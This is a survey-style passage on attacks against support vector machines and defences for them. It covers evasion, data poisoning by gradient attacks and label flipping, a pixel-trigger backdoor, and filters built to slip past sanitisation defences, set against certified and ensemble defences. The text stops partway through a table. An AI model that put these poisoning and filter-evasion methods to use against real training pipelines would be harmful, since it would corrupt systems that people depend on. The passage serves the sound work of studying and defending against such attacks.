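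Another option is to weight errors on the two classes differently. Since attackers alter only malicious inputs, the SVM could allow for larger shifts in that class. Russu reports a result by Katsumata and Takeda that unequal error weighting achieves this. In a linear SVM, giving more weight to missed malware tends to move the boundary towards the legitimate class, which increases false alarms. When Russu held false alarms at 1%, unequal weighting improved security only slightly, and most of the gain came from choosing the right penalty.

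### Training against the worst change

A designer can build the attacker's best move into the training loss instead of choosing a penalty. Suppose a spammer can delete any one word from a message. In a linear filter, the best word to delete is the one that adds most to the score. A message whose words contribute 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4, with b = −0.5, scores 2.5 and has no hinge loss. Without its strongest word, it scores 0.5 and has a loss of 0.5. If the words contributed 1.0 each, the message would still score 1.5 after the deletion and have no loss. Training on the loss after deletion therefore favours filters that rely on several words. Globerson and Roweis proposed this kind of training in 2006.

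Such methods can describe an attacker's options more precisely than a norm can, but Russu points out that they need more computing time and memory than ordinary SVM training. Some methods based on game theory also require the attacker's objective to be twice differentiable, which rules out a limit on the sum of absolute changes.

The worst change has no simple formula for kernel models, so Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) approximate it in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the score near a training point can move by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the score's gradient there. Their method adds this amount to the training loss at every point. This is the same dual-norm formula, with the local gradient in place of w, and the limit on changes applies to each training point separately.

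The approximation is reliable only for small ε. It also needs a loss and a kernel that can be differentiated twice, which excludes the SVM's hinge loss. Yadav and colleagues therefore used it with *kernel logistic regression*, which is closely related to the SVM but has a smooth loss. The extra training made that model more robust.

### Enclosing the legitimate class

The one-feature example also shows why the constant b matters for security. With b = 0.1, an input far from all the training data scores about 0.1 and is classified as malicious, so the attacker has to move it close to the legitimate point. If b is −0.1 instead, the same input scores about −0.1 and passes even though it resembles nothing legitimate. Biggio and colleagues call such areas blind spots and suggest penalising a classifier for treating them as legitimate.

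An attacker who has to imitate legitimate inputs may fail, because a malicious file must still contain a working exploit. But a tight enclosure also excludes unusual legitimate inputs. In the example, raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the accepted region from about 1.5 on either side of the legitimate point to about 0.8. A legitimate input at 5.2, which would have passed before the change, would then set off a false alarm. Biggio and colleagues expect any such improvement to have this kind of drawback.

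Russu describes a design that tries to keep the accuracy of an ordinary classifier while closing the blind spots. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns from both classes, while a one-class SVM learns only the region that benign files occupy. A second one-class SVM makes the final decision from both models' outputs, so a file that evades the forest can still look abnormal.

No decision boundary can separate malicious files from legitimate ones if an attacker can give them the same features. In that case, as Russu argues, the weakness is in the features, not the classifier. Biggio and colleagues raised this possibility for PDF detection, because the keywords their attack added most were common in legitimate files and easy to insert. Better training may not fix a detector that only counts keywords.

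### What can be certified for a kernel SVM

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the decision. Every linear SVM already has such a proof, because |g(x)| divided by the dual norm of w equals the size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

A formula that Xu and colleagues use gives a weaker guarantee for a Gaussian SVM. When an input moves by a straight-line distance r, its image in the kernel's high-dimensional space moves by √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)). The score can change by at most this distance times ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is now the length of the weight vector in that space. With a score of g = 1, ‖w‖ = 5 and γ = 1, no change shorter than 0.14 can get the input through. With γ = 0.1, this limit rises to 0.45.

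These guarantees are usually pessimistic because they allow the image to move in any direction, while real inputs can reach only some of them. Yadav and colleagues describe earlier training methods based on such bounds as often over-conservative. They offer no certificate for their own models and call bounds specific to kernel models important future work.

The right width for the kernel is also in dispute. Russu recommends a small γ because it gives a smoother score. The bound above supports this choice if g and ‖w‖ stay the same, but retraining changes both. Yadav and colleagues found that narrower kernels (larger γ) were more robust. They report that Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, attacked Gaussian SVMs and similarly found that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness helped substantially. Part of that gain might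 come from attacks stalling in the larger flat areas that a narrow kernel leaves.

Russu also recommends matching the kernel to the attacker, with a Gaussian kernel when the attacker is limited in the straight-line distance an input can move, and a Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ × sum of absolute differences), when the limit is on the total change across features. This is plausible, but the bound offered in support does not hold in general, so the kernel has to be chosen by testing. For the Gaussian kernel, the bound requires squared distances to obey the triangle inequality, which they do not. For example, two steps of length 1 in the same direction give a squared distance of 4, but the inequality would allow at most 2.

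### Kernel models under stronger attacks

In a November 2026 study, Yadav and colleagues compared kernel models with neural networks on several sets of small images. They ran two gradient attacks on each model and recorded the lower of the two accuracies. As the attack budget grew, the kernel models, including SVMs, lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks, and the gap reached 40 percentage points in some tests with more than two classes. On images of clothing, an SVM with a Laplacian kernel was also 0.6 percentage points more accurate than a simple network before any attack.

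The SVM did not do well on every test. The table shows accuracy on ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters, where random guessing would score about 10%. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 40 of its 255 grey levels. The two networks had undergone adversarial training, meaning they learned from attacked inputs generated during training.

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
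| Kernel logistic regression, Gaussian | 73.4% |
| Small convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| SVM, Gaussian | 16.2% |
| Kernel ridge regression (squared loss), Gaussian | 12.5% |

All three kernel models use the same type of kernel, so the kernel alone cannot explain the 73.4%. The loss function and tuning evidently matter a great deal. Kernel logistic regression's robustness also came with lower accuracy on unaltered images than almost all the other models achieved. An earlier thesis by Wang (2021) found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Yadav and colleagues, who cite the thesis, attribute their own better results to the Laplacian kernel and to careful tuning of the Gaussian one.

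High accuracy under a gradient attack can also mean that the attack got stuck, as in the one-feature example. To check for this, Yadav and colleagues ran a second kind of attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. They found no sign of the problem in the full kernel models. But on a model that used random features to approximate the Laplacian kernel with less computation, the second attack reduced accuracy well below the level that the gradient attacks had reached, so that model was less robust than it had appeared.

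The researchers acknowledge that their main attacks were developed for neural networks and may make kernel models look more robust than they are, though they think this is unlikely. The kernel models' advantage was also smaller on harder images. In tests on five randomly chosen pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the kernel models beat the fully connected network on four pairs, by at most 4%.

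## How do poisoned training points mislead a support vector machine?

An attacker who cannot get an input past a trained SVM may be able to poison its training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that attackers usually cannot edit an existing training database but may well be able to add to it. Malware detectors, for example, often learn from samples collected through public repositories and honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks.

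### A problem inside a problem

Suppose the attacker adds one point x_c with the label y_c. The SVM trains on the honest data plus this point, and the attacker scores the result on separate validation data from the same source. The attacker's problem is to

maximise Σ max(0, 1 − yₖg(xₖ)) over all permitted x_c

where the sum runs over the validation points and g is the SVM trained with x_c included. This is called a bilevel problem, because one optimisation (training the SVM) sits inside another (choosing the point). The attacker uses the hinge loss because it changes gradually as x_c moves, while the number of errors changes in jumps.

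In an invented example, an SVM with one feature and C = 1 trains on legitimate inputs at −3 and −1 and malicious inputs at 1 and 3. It learns g(x) = x, so the boundary is at 0. An attacker then copies the malicious input at 3, labels the copy legitimate and adds it to the training data. The retrained SVM has g(x) = 0.5x − 0.5, which puts the boundary at 1. A malicious input at 0.8, which the first SVM would have caught, now passes as legitimate.

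### Predicting how the SVM will respond

The 2012 attack also starts by copying a training point and giving the copy, x_c, the wrong label. It then moves x_c in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest. To find that direction, the attacker must calculate how moving x_c changes the weights αᵢ of other training points and the constant b.

Biggio and colleagues calculate these changes from the conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. One of these is that the weights of the two classes have equal totals. If the poisoned point violates the margin and moves very slightly, points beyond the margin keep their weight of 0 and points that violate it keep theirs of C. Only b and the weights of the points on the margin adjust, by amounts that satisfy

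Σ yⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)Δαⱼ + Δb + y_cCΔk(xᵢ, x_c) = 0 for each point i on the margin

Σ yⱼΔαⱼ = 0

Both sums run over the points on the margin. The first line keeps each of those points at its current score, and the second keeps the classes balanced. With m points on the margin, there are m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns. Solving them gives the change in g at every validation point, and therefore the slope of the validation loss.

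The attacker moves x_c a small fixed distance up that slope, retrains the SVM and repeats until the loss no longer rises noticeably. Retraining takes fairly little computation because an incremental method can update the previous solution.

These equations hold only while each training point stays in its group. In the example, the points at −1 and 3 are on the margin after poisoning, each with a weight of 0.625. If the poisoned point moves right by a small distance, each weight rises by a quarter of that distance. This exactly offsets the point's added effect, so the boundary stays at 1. But both weights reach the cap of 1 when the poisoned point is at 4.5, and they cannot rise further to offset any more movement. With the poisoned point at 4.9, the boundary is at 7 or beyond. Once the poisoned point reaches 5, the SVM classifies every input as legitimate.

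The equations solved at 3 do not predict this collapse. Biggio and colleagues had no quick way to find the largest step that leaves the groups unchanged, so they took many tiny ones. Even tiny steps would fail in the example, because the loss is flat between 3 and 4.5, so the attack would stop where it started. The attack can also stall if the poisoned point ends up beyond the margin on the side that matches its false label. Its weight is then 0, so moving it slightly has no effect.

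### What limits a single point

The poisoned point's weight cannot exceed C, so in a linear SVM it adds a vector of length at most C‖x_c‖ to w. A smaller C reduces this effect, but it also lowers the cap on the weights of the clean points that counteract it. The bound is also proportional to the length of x_c, so without limits on feature values, an attacker can increase the effect indefinitely by moving the point further away. If the feature in the example could not exceed 4, moving the copy to the right of 3 would gain the attacker nothing.

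Biggio and colleagues confined the attack on a linear SVM to a box around the data. In an artificial test with two features, the poisoned point ended up in a corner of that box. A Gaussian kernel limits the point's direct contribution to any score to at most C, because the kernel's value never exceeds 1. The total effect can be larger, because adding the point also changes the other weights and b.

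The method works for any kernel with a known derivative, and it produces an actual input. Some earlier attacks on kernel learners produced only a point in the kernel's high-dimensional space, which an attacker cannot practically turn into an input.

### One wrong digit among a hundred

The main experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each SVM was trained on 100 images, the attacker had 500 validation images, and the final test used about 2,000 images per digit.

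In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack began with a 7 labelled as a 1, a 9 labelled as an 8 or a 4 labelled as a 0. As the attack went on, the image looked more like its false label: the bottom of the 7 straightened, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, and the 4 gained a ring of noise around its edge. The finished attack did considerably more damage than a single random label flip, as measured by the error rate after the first step.

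These runs show the attack at its best, because Biggio and colleagues ran each attack from five starting points and kept the best result, according to their 2014 chapter. They also tested attacks with several points, adding them one at a time without restarts and averaging the results over randomly drawn training sets. The error rose steadily with the number of poisoned points, but the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. These averages are a better guide to the typical danger than the single-point runs, although results varied widely between runs, which the researchers attribute to the small data sets.

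The set-up also favoured the attacker. Each image has 784 pixels, so the SVM had far more features than training examples, which usually lets a linear model fit even a wrong label. The simulated attacker knew every training image, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. They suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data instead, but did not test this.

The attack makes two further assumptions that may not hold in practice. It assumes that the attacker chooses the poisoned point's label, but a spam filter may learn from labels that its users assign. It also assumes that the attacker can feed the poisoned point directly to the SVM. This is possible with a digit image, but a spammer would have to write an email that produces the desired feature values.

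### Attacks that only flip labels

Some attackers can influence labels without crafting any inputs. For instance, a collaborative spam filter learns from its users' reports, so an attacker can open an account and submit false reports. Such an attacker must choose which labels to flip, up to a maximum number.

Trying every combination of label flips is infeasible. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, calculate that there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. They ran an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Using the current SVM's scores to choose flips one at a time also works poorly, because each flip can change the SVM.

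An earlier attack, from *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), generates random sets of label flips and keeps the most damaging one. It is more likely to flip the labels of points that the SVM classifies confidently, and it chooses flips in the two classes that tilt the boundary in the same direction.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the bilevel problem with an easier one. Their method, ALFA, looks for labels that the original SVM fits badly but a retrained SVM would fit well. An SVM trained on such labels is likely to do badly on the true ones. ALFA includes every training point twice, once with each label, and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1. It alternates between training an SVM on the weighted copies and adjusting the weights to suit that SVM, within the limit on flips. Once the weights settle, it flips the labels of the points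 whose falsely labelled copies have the largest weights. The weights usually settled within 5 to 10 rounds, which took about 3 seconds for 300 training points.

Flipping 20 labels chosen by ALFA raised the error of a Gaussian SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one artificial data set and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, each with 100 training points. Flipping 20 random labels hardly changed the error. Xiao and colleagues then measured what share of the labels an attacker must flip to push the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The table gives results for three of their ten public data sets, with 200 training points each.

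| Data set and kernel | Random flips | Points furthest from the boundary first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a9a, linear | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| satimage, linear | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| covtype, linear | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| a9a, Gaussian | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| satimage, Gaussian | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| covtype, Gaussian | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

Against linear SVMs, flipping the labels of the points furthest from the boundary worked about as well as ALFA. ALFA's advantage was clearer against Gaussian SVMs, which were also easier to poison. Some of the most striking results probably reflect weak models. On covtype, for example, randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels was enough to ruin the Gaussian SVM, so it can't have been much better than guessing beforehand. Training size also mattered for the Gaussian SVMs. On a9a, the share of labels ALFA had to flip to ruin the model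 rose from 7.7% with 100 training points to 14.1% with 300. The linear SVMs showed no such general trend.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested stronger attacks on tuned SVMs in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a 2014 study that appeared as a preprint in 2022. On an artificial data set with a curved boundary, flipping 10% of the labels raised a Gaussian SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%, while the most damaging of ten random attempts raised it to only 5.9%. The most damaging attack built up groups of flips that reinforced one another, but it took much more computation than ALFA. The Gaussian kernel limits the influence of distant points, but this gave little protection because the attacker changed labels without moving the inputs.

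### How random errors compare

Recent tests confirm that SVMs tolerate random label errors fairly well. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained a linear SVM to recognise all ten digits from 8,000 MNIST images. Its accuracy on clean data was 84.0%. Randomly changing 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels lowered it by 2.75, 3.55 and 4.95 percentage points. On images of clothing, accuracy fell by between 5 and 7 points.

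*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports an SVM whose accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels had been flipped, and calls the SVM remarkably robust to this attack. That conclusion is too broad. The result presumably depends on having several classes, with the false labels spread among them, because with only two classes, a learner that follows mostly wrong labels will get most answers wrong. An attacker can also choose flips that all push the boundary the same way. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) accordingly treats deliberately chosen label errors as a separate problem from ordinary noise.

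### Cheaper, exact and targeted attacks

Later researchers tried to reduce the computation that repeated retraining requires. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), describes a label-flipping attack by Paudice and colleagues that uses heuristics to limit computation. It multiplied the classification error by 6.0 on MNIST, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast cancer data. The survey also covers back-gradient optimisation, in which Muñoz-González and colleagues trace the learning process backwards to find how a poisoned point affected the result. This method can attack neural networks and problems with more than two classes, but it crafts one point at a time and still needs a lot of computing power.

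*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes back-gradient optimisation as approximating the bilevel solution without explicitly solving the inner training problem, and lists MetaPoison as a later bilevel attack that scales better. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the amount of computation bilevel optimisation requires has made heuristic attacks appealing.

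None of this shows how much damage the worst possible attack could do. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Solving it completely gives an attack that is provably the most damaging. For a linear SVM with 100 training points and nine features, their solver finished within an hour only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. The result also applies only to one training run, with a fixed starting point and data order. For more flips, the solver still gave a guaranteed limit on the damage, which makes the method useful for certified defences. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation to another simple classifier. For SVMs trained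 on data of realistic size, experiments still give only a lower bound on the damage the best attacker could do.

Attackers may also want to produce a particular model rather than just a high error rate. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025), which concerns intelligent transport systems, describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a target model, such as an SVM with a particular boundary, and looks for the smallest changes to the training data that steer the learner towards it. Like the 2012 attack, it assumes full knowledge of the data and the model.

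An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an SVM. Khan and Abusaqer added a small white square to 5% of their MNIST training images and labelled those images as zeros. The linear SVM then classified 99.6% of other digits that had the square as zeros, while its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

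## What protects the training of a support vector machine from poisoned data?

The simplest protection against poisoned training data is to remove suspicious points before training, which researchers call data sanitisation. A defender can also change the training method so that a few bad points affect the model less. Both approaches have worked well, but much less so when attackers plan for them.

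### Filters that remove outliers

A poisoned point that closely resembles the rest of its class barely moves the boundary, so the attacker usually wants points that differ from clean ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters designed to detect such differences. Each filter scores every training point and removes the highest-scoring share of each class.

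| Filter | Score of a training point |
|---|---|
| Sphere | Distance to the average of its class |
| Slab | Distance to that average, measured only along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Hinge loss under an SVM trained on all the data |
| Subspace | Distance to a low-dimensional space that contains most of the variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point |

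A filter usually has to learn what is normal from the same data that the attacker has poisoned. In the example from the previous section, the legitimate inputs were at −3 and −1, and the attacker added a malicious input at 3 with the label "legitimate". The true average of the legitimate class is −2, which is 5 away from the malicious input and 1 away from each legitimate one. But the filter averages all three points and gets −0.33, which is 3.3 away from the malicious input and 2.7 away from the legitimate input at −3. If the attacker adds the malicious input twice, the average moves to 0.5, and the legitimate input at −3 becomes the most distant point. A sphere filter that removes one point would discard that input and keep both malicious ones.

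Some defenders avoid this problem by starting from a small set of data they know to be clean. Reject on Negative Impact, which Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters in 2008, trains one model on the trusted data and another on the trusted data plus one new point. If the new point noticeably worsens the results on validation data, the defender rejects it. The defender must train a new model for every candidate point, and tests each point alone, so points that do little harm individually can pass and cause damage together. A point that changes the decision on one particular future input may not affect validation accuracy. Koh and colleagues add that trusted data can be expensive to collect, and that an attacker who manages to corrupt it defeats the defence.

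Paudice and colleagues, whose label-flipping attack appears in the previous section, proposed correcting labels instead of removing points. If enough of a training point's nearest neighbours share a label, their method gives the point that label. This corrects a single mislabelled point surrounded by correctly labelled ones. But when several poisoned points lie close together, they are one another's nearest neighbours, so their false labels can remain uncorrected.

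### Curie

In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) designed a filter for SVMs that are periodically retrained on newly collected data, such as those in a biometric login system that adapts to changes in its users. They assume that the attacker knows the training data and every setting of the SVM, and adds a few training points so that the retrained system accepts more intruders.

The Curie defence relies on the fact that a point with a flipped label still resembles its original class. It first clusters the training points by their features alone. It then adds each point's label as an extra coordinate, multiplied by a weight, and calculates the point's average squared distance to the others in its cluster. It removes points whose average is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for the whole data set.

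Suppose a data set is one cluster of ten points, the average squared distance between their features is 4, and ω is 10. If one point has a false label, it differs in label from all nine others and scores 4 + 100 = 104. Each correctly labelled point differs in label from only one of its nine neighbours and scores about 15. The mislabelled point's score is 3 standard deviations above the mean, so Curie removes that point.

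Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1. They created the poisoned points with the 2012 gradient attack and used a linear SVM with C = 1.

| Poisoned points | Accuracy without Curie | Accuracy with Curie | False positives without Curie | False positives with Curie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 50 (2%) | 95.7% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| 125 (5%) | 85.1% | 99.0% | 22.1% | 1.9% |

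Curie almost completely cancelled the attack, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points when there was no poison. It helped less with three digits, where 125 poisoned points lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 91.8% without Curie and to 96.1% with it. Laishram and Phoha say that Curie is not very sensitive to ω. At 2% poison, accuracy stayed at 99% or above for the values of ω they tried between 100 and 5,000, but it fell to 91.7% at 10,000, which is lower than with no filter.

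These tests give little evidence of how well Curie works against an attacker who knows it is in use. In the ten-point example, three falsely labelled points are enough to get past the filter. Each of them scores about 82 and each honest point about 37, which puts the false ones only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Laishram and Phoha recognised that an attacker would need points that both pass the filter and poison the SVM, but they knew of no attack that did both.

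### A limit on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds points to an SVM's training data and has to get them past a given filter. Let ε be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. For any linear model, the limit is

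average hinge loss on the clean data + ε × largest hinge loss of any point that could pass the filter

The average loss on new inputs is close to that on the clean training data if the data set is large and the model is suitably regularised. Adding the poisoned points cannot reduce the total training loss, because the hinge loss is never negative. The SVM minimises this total, so no other permitted model has a lower loss on the clean and poisoned data combined. The attacker increases a fixed model's total loss the most by putting every poisoned point where the loss is largest, which gives the formula. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate.

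Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and the attacker adds 3% poison. If the worst point that can pass the filter has a loss of 2, the limit is 0.08. If that point has a loss of 20, the limit is 0.62, which guarantees very little.

Steinhardt and colleagues search for the model that gives the lowest limit. Their algorithm finds the worst permitted point for the current model, adjusts the model to fit that point better, and repeats. The points it finds also form an attack, which nearly reached the limit on the image data.

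One study combined the sphere and slab filters and first tested them with the true class averages, an unrealistic advantage. It then repeated the image tests with averages computed from the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to do.

| Data set | Features | Poison added | Error before | Error after, true averages | Error after, poisoned averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
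| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% | Not tested |

When the filter used the true averages, the calculated limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. On the reviews, a tenth as much poison almost doubled the error, even though the filter used the true averages there too.

The difference comes from how much room the filters leave the attacker. The two digits form well-separated groups, so a point that passes both filters cannot be far on the wrong side of the boundary. The reviews have tens of thousands of word features, most of which are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. These features push honest points away from their class average without separating the classes. If each one varies with a standard deviation of 1, an honest point is typically a distance of about 3 from its class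 average with 9 features and about 100 with 10,000. A sphere that keeps most honest points must therefore be very large. The slab limits movement only along the line between the class averages, so the attacker can still move points in other directions.

Poisoned averages are a separate weakness. At 30% poison, the attacker can shift them enough to rotate the slab and place poisoned points far beyond the other class. At 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image data sets.

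The limit is approximate because it assumes that the filter keeps the clean points that matter and that training and test losses are close. Calculating it requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the limit for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

### Attacks that pass the filters

The five filters in the first table defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. None of those attacks took the filters into account, so the group designed three that did.

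Their attacks place the poisoned points close together, so each point has near neighbours and passes the nearest-neighbour filter. A tight group also tends to pass the loss and subspace filters, because the model each filter relies on is more likely to fit a group than a single stray point. The attacker loses little by concentrating the points. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM and a fixed filter that permits a convex region for each class, copies of two distinct points can produce any model that a larger variety of points could. Small random changes to the copies prevent a defender from simply deleting duplicates.

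To pass the sphere and slab filters, the attacks search only the permitted region for the most damaging points. Two of the attacks also use a decoy, a model that makes many errors on test data but has a low loss on the clean training data. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that lead the SVM towards the decoy and that the decoy fits well. If the attack works, the trained SVM resembles the decoy, so the poisoned points have a low loss and the loss filter keeps them.

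With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The defender used one of five filters to remove 5% of each class, and the attacks succeeded against all five. One of the decoy attacks took 27 seconds on the email data, while the slowest of the three attacks took 286 minutes to reach an error of 17%.

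The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. The strongest attack on the email filter produced an error of 23.7% with the test data and 19.0% without it. The loss filter became much more effective when the defender trained with a different loss function or stopped training early, because the attacker had predicted the wrong model. The poisoned points often carry labels that a human expert would dispute, so manual review might catch some that automatic filters miss.

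When a filter stops an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, the result mainly shows that the attack's points happened to be unusual. When Koh and colleagues spread out the poisoned points in their slowest attack, the loss and subspace filters held the error to 11% or less. A defender who tested only that version would have greatly overestimated both filters. Curie's results have the same limitation, because it was tested against an attack designed for an unprotected SVM.

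### Training that limits each point's influence

A defender can also keep all the data and reduce the effect of false labels on training. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a correction for label noise in the 2011 study that introduced their random label-flipping attack. SVM training uses the products yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) for all pairs of training points. If each label is wrong with probability μ, independently of the others, the average product for two different points shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2μ)². The product of a point with itself stays the same, because flipping its label changes both signs. With μ = 0.1, training on these averages multiplies the products between different points by 0.64. This increases the relative penalty on large weights αᵢ, so the SVM spreads its weight over more training points.

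The correction suits accidental errors better than deliberate ones, because an attacker does not flip labels independently. The defender also has to guess μ.

Another option is to cap the loss on each point. The hinge loss has no maximum, so a single point far on the wrong side can outweigh many correctly labelled ones. In the earlier example, one falsely labelled point at 3 moved the boundary from 0 to 1. On the poisoned data, the original model g(x) = x has an objective value of 4.5, with 0.5 from its weight and 4 from the false label. The poisoned model, g(x) = 0.5x − 0.5, has a lower value of 3.125. If each point's loss is capped at 2, the original model's value falls to 2.5 while the poisoned model's stays at 3.125, so the best boundary remains at 0 however far to the right the attacker moves the point. But two copies of the falsely labelled point defeat this cap, because the original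 model's value rises to 4.5 again, while a model that calls every input legitimate has a value of 4.

In principle, a learner that minimised the number of training errors would be very hard to poison. Koh and colleagues point out that 3% poison could then add only about 3 percentage points of error on the clean training data, whereas their attack added 21 points on test emails. However, minimising the number of errors is computationally hard. A capped loss approximates the error count more closely than the hinge loss does, but it makes the training problem non-convex, and an attacker could try to steer training into a bad local minimum.

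Stronger regularisation, set by a smaller C, limits the weight of each poisoned point, but it does not always reduce the damage. When Koh and colleagues tested attacks against the sphere filter, the error generally rose as they increased the regularisation. A heavily regularised SVM cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fits some of the clean ones poorly. They note that a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues found the opposite on image data. That study used no filters and had few training points relative to the number of features, so the right amount of regularisation probably depends on the setting.

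### Bagging and voting

In bagging, the defender trains many models on random samples of the training data and combines their decisions. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning, treating the poisoned points as outliers that would appear in only some of the samples. Laishram and Phoha object that the defence required between 3 and 50 classifiers and that the tests did not include optimised attacks.

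Smaller samples are much more likely to contain no poisoned points. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training points are poisoned. Standard bagging draws 1,000 points with replacement for each model, and the chance that a sample contains no poison is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If each sample has only 50 points, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so most of the models are clean. In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) used this kind of reasoning to prove how many poisoned points a vote over random samples can tolerate before its decision might change. Their guarantee for bagging is tighter than those in earlier work.

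The proof is simpler if the training sets do not overlap. The defender assigns each point to one subset by a fixed rule that depends only on that point, then trains one SVM on each subset. An added point enters only one subset, so it can change at most one SVM's vote.

Suppose 11 SVMs vote on an email, with 9 calling it malicious and 2 calling it legitimate. Each changed vote takes one from the majority and gives it to the minority:

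| SVMs changed | Malicious | Legitimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | Malicious |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | Malicious |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Malicious |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Malicious |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Legitimate |

The attacker therefore has to add at least 4 poisoned points, one in each of four subsets whose SVMs voted "malicious". An attacker who can replace existing points might need only two replacements, because each one can change two votes by removing a point from one subset and adding a point to another.

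This guarantee holds even if the poisoned points look normal, because it does not depend on recognising them. But it covers only small amounts of poison. Even a unanimous vote of 11 SVMs can tolerate only 5 added points. To withstand 300 poisoned points added to 10,000 clean ones, a defender would need at least 601 SVMs, each trained on about 17 points, and they would all have to agree. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* therefore argues that the way to improve these voting schemes is to find learners that need less data.

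According to *UTrace* (2024), most certified defences against poisoning train large ensembles of this kind. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead derives guarantees for single models trained by gradient descent.

### How many labels must change to alter one decision?

Many attackers want to change a single decision. A loan applicant, for example, may want the bank's model to approve one application. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only flip training labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. It defines robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target input the attacker's chosen label.

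The one-feature example has legitimate inputs at −3 and −1 and malicious ones at 1 and 3. If the attacker wants an input at 2 to pass as legitimate, flipping the label at 1 is enough, because a boundary at 2.5 then fits all the labels. The robustness for this target is therefore 1.

Gupta and colleagues proved that calculating the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip to give a target the desired label is NP-complete in general, so they bound it from both sides. For the lower bound, they divide the training data into small groups, find the exact minimum for each group and add up the results. This is a valid bound because any classifier that gives the target the desired label must disagree with at least that many of the original labels in each group. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label to the training data and train a classifier.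 If it gives the target that label, flipping the labels of the original training points it gets wrong is sufficient.

They calculated both bounds for every test input in 15 data sets, then flipped the labels that gave the upper bound and retrained. The table shows averages for four of the data sets.

| Data set | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Target received the desired label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
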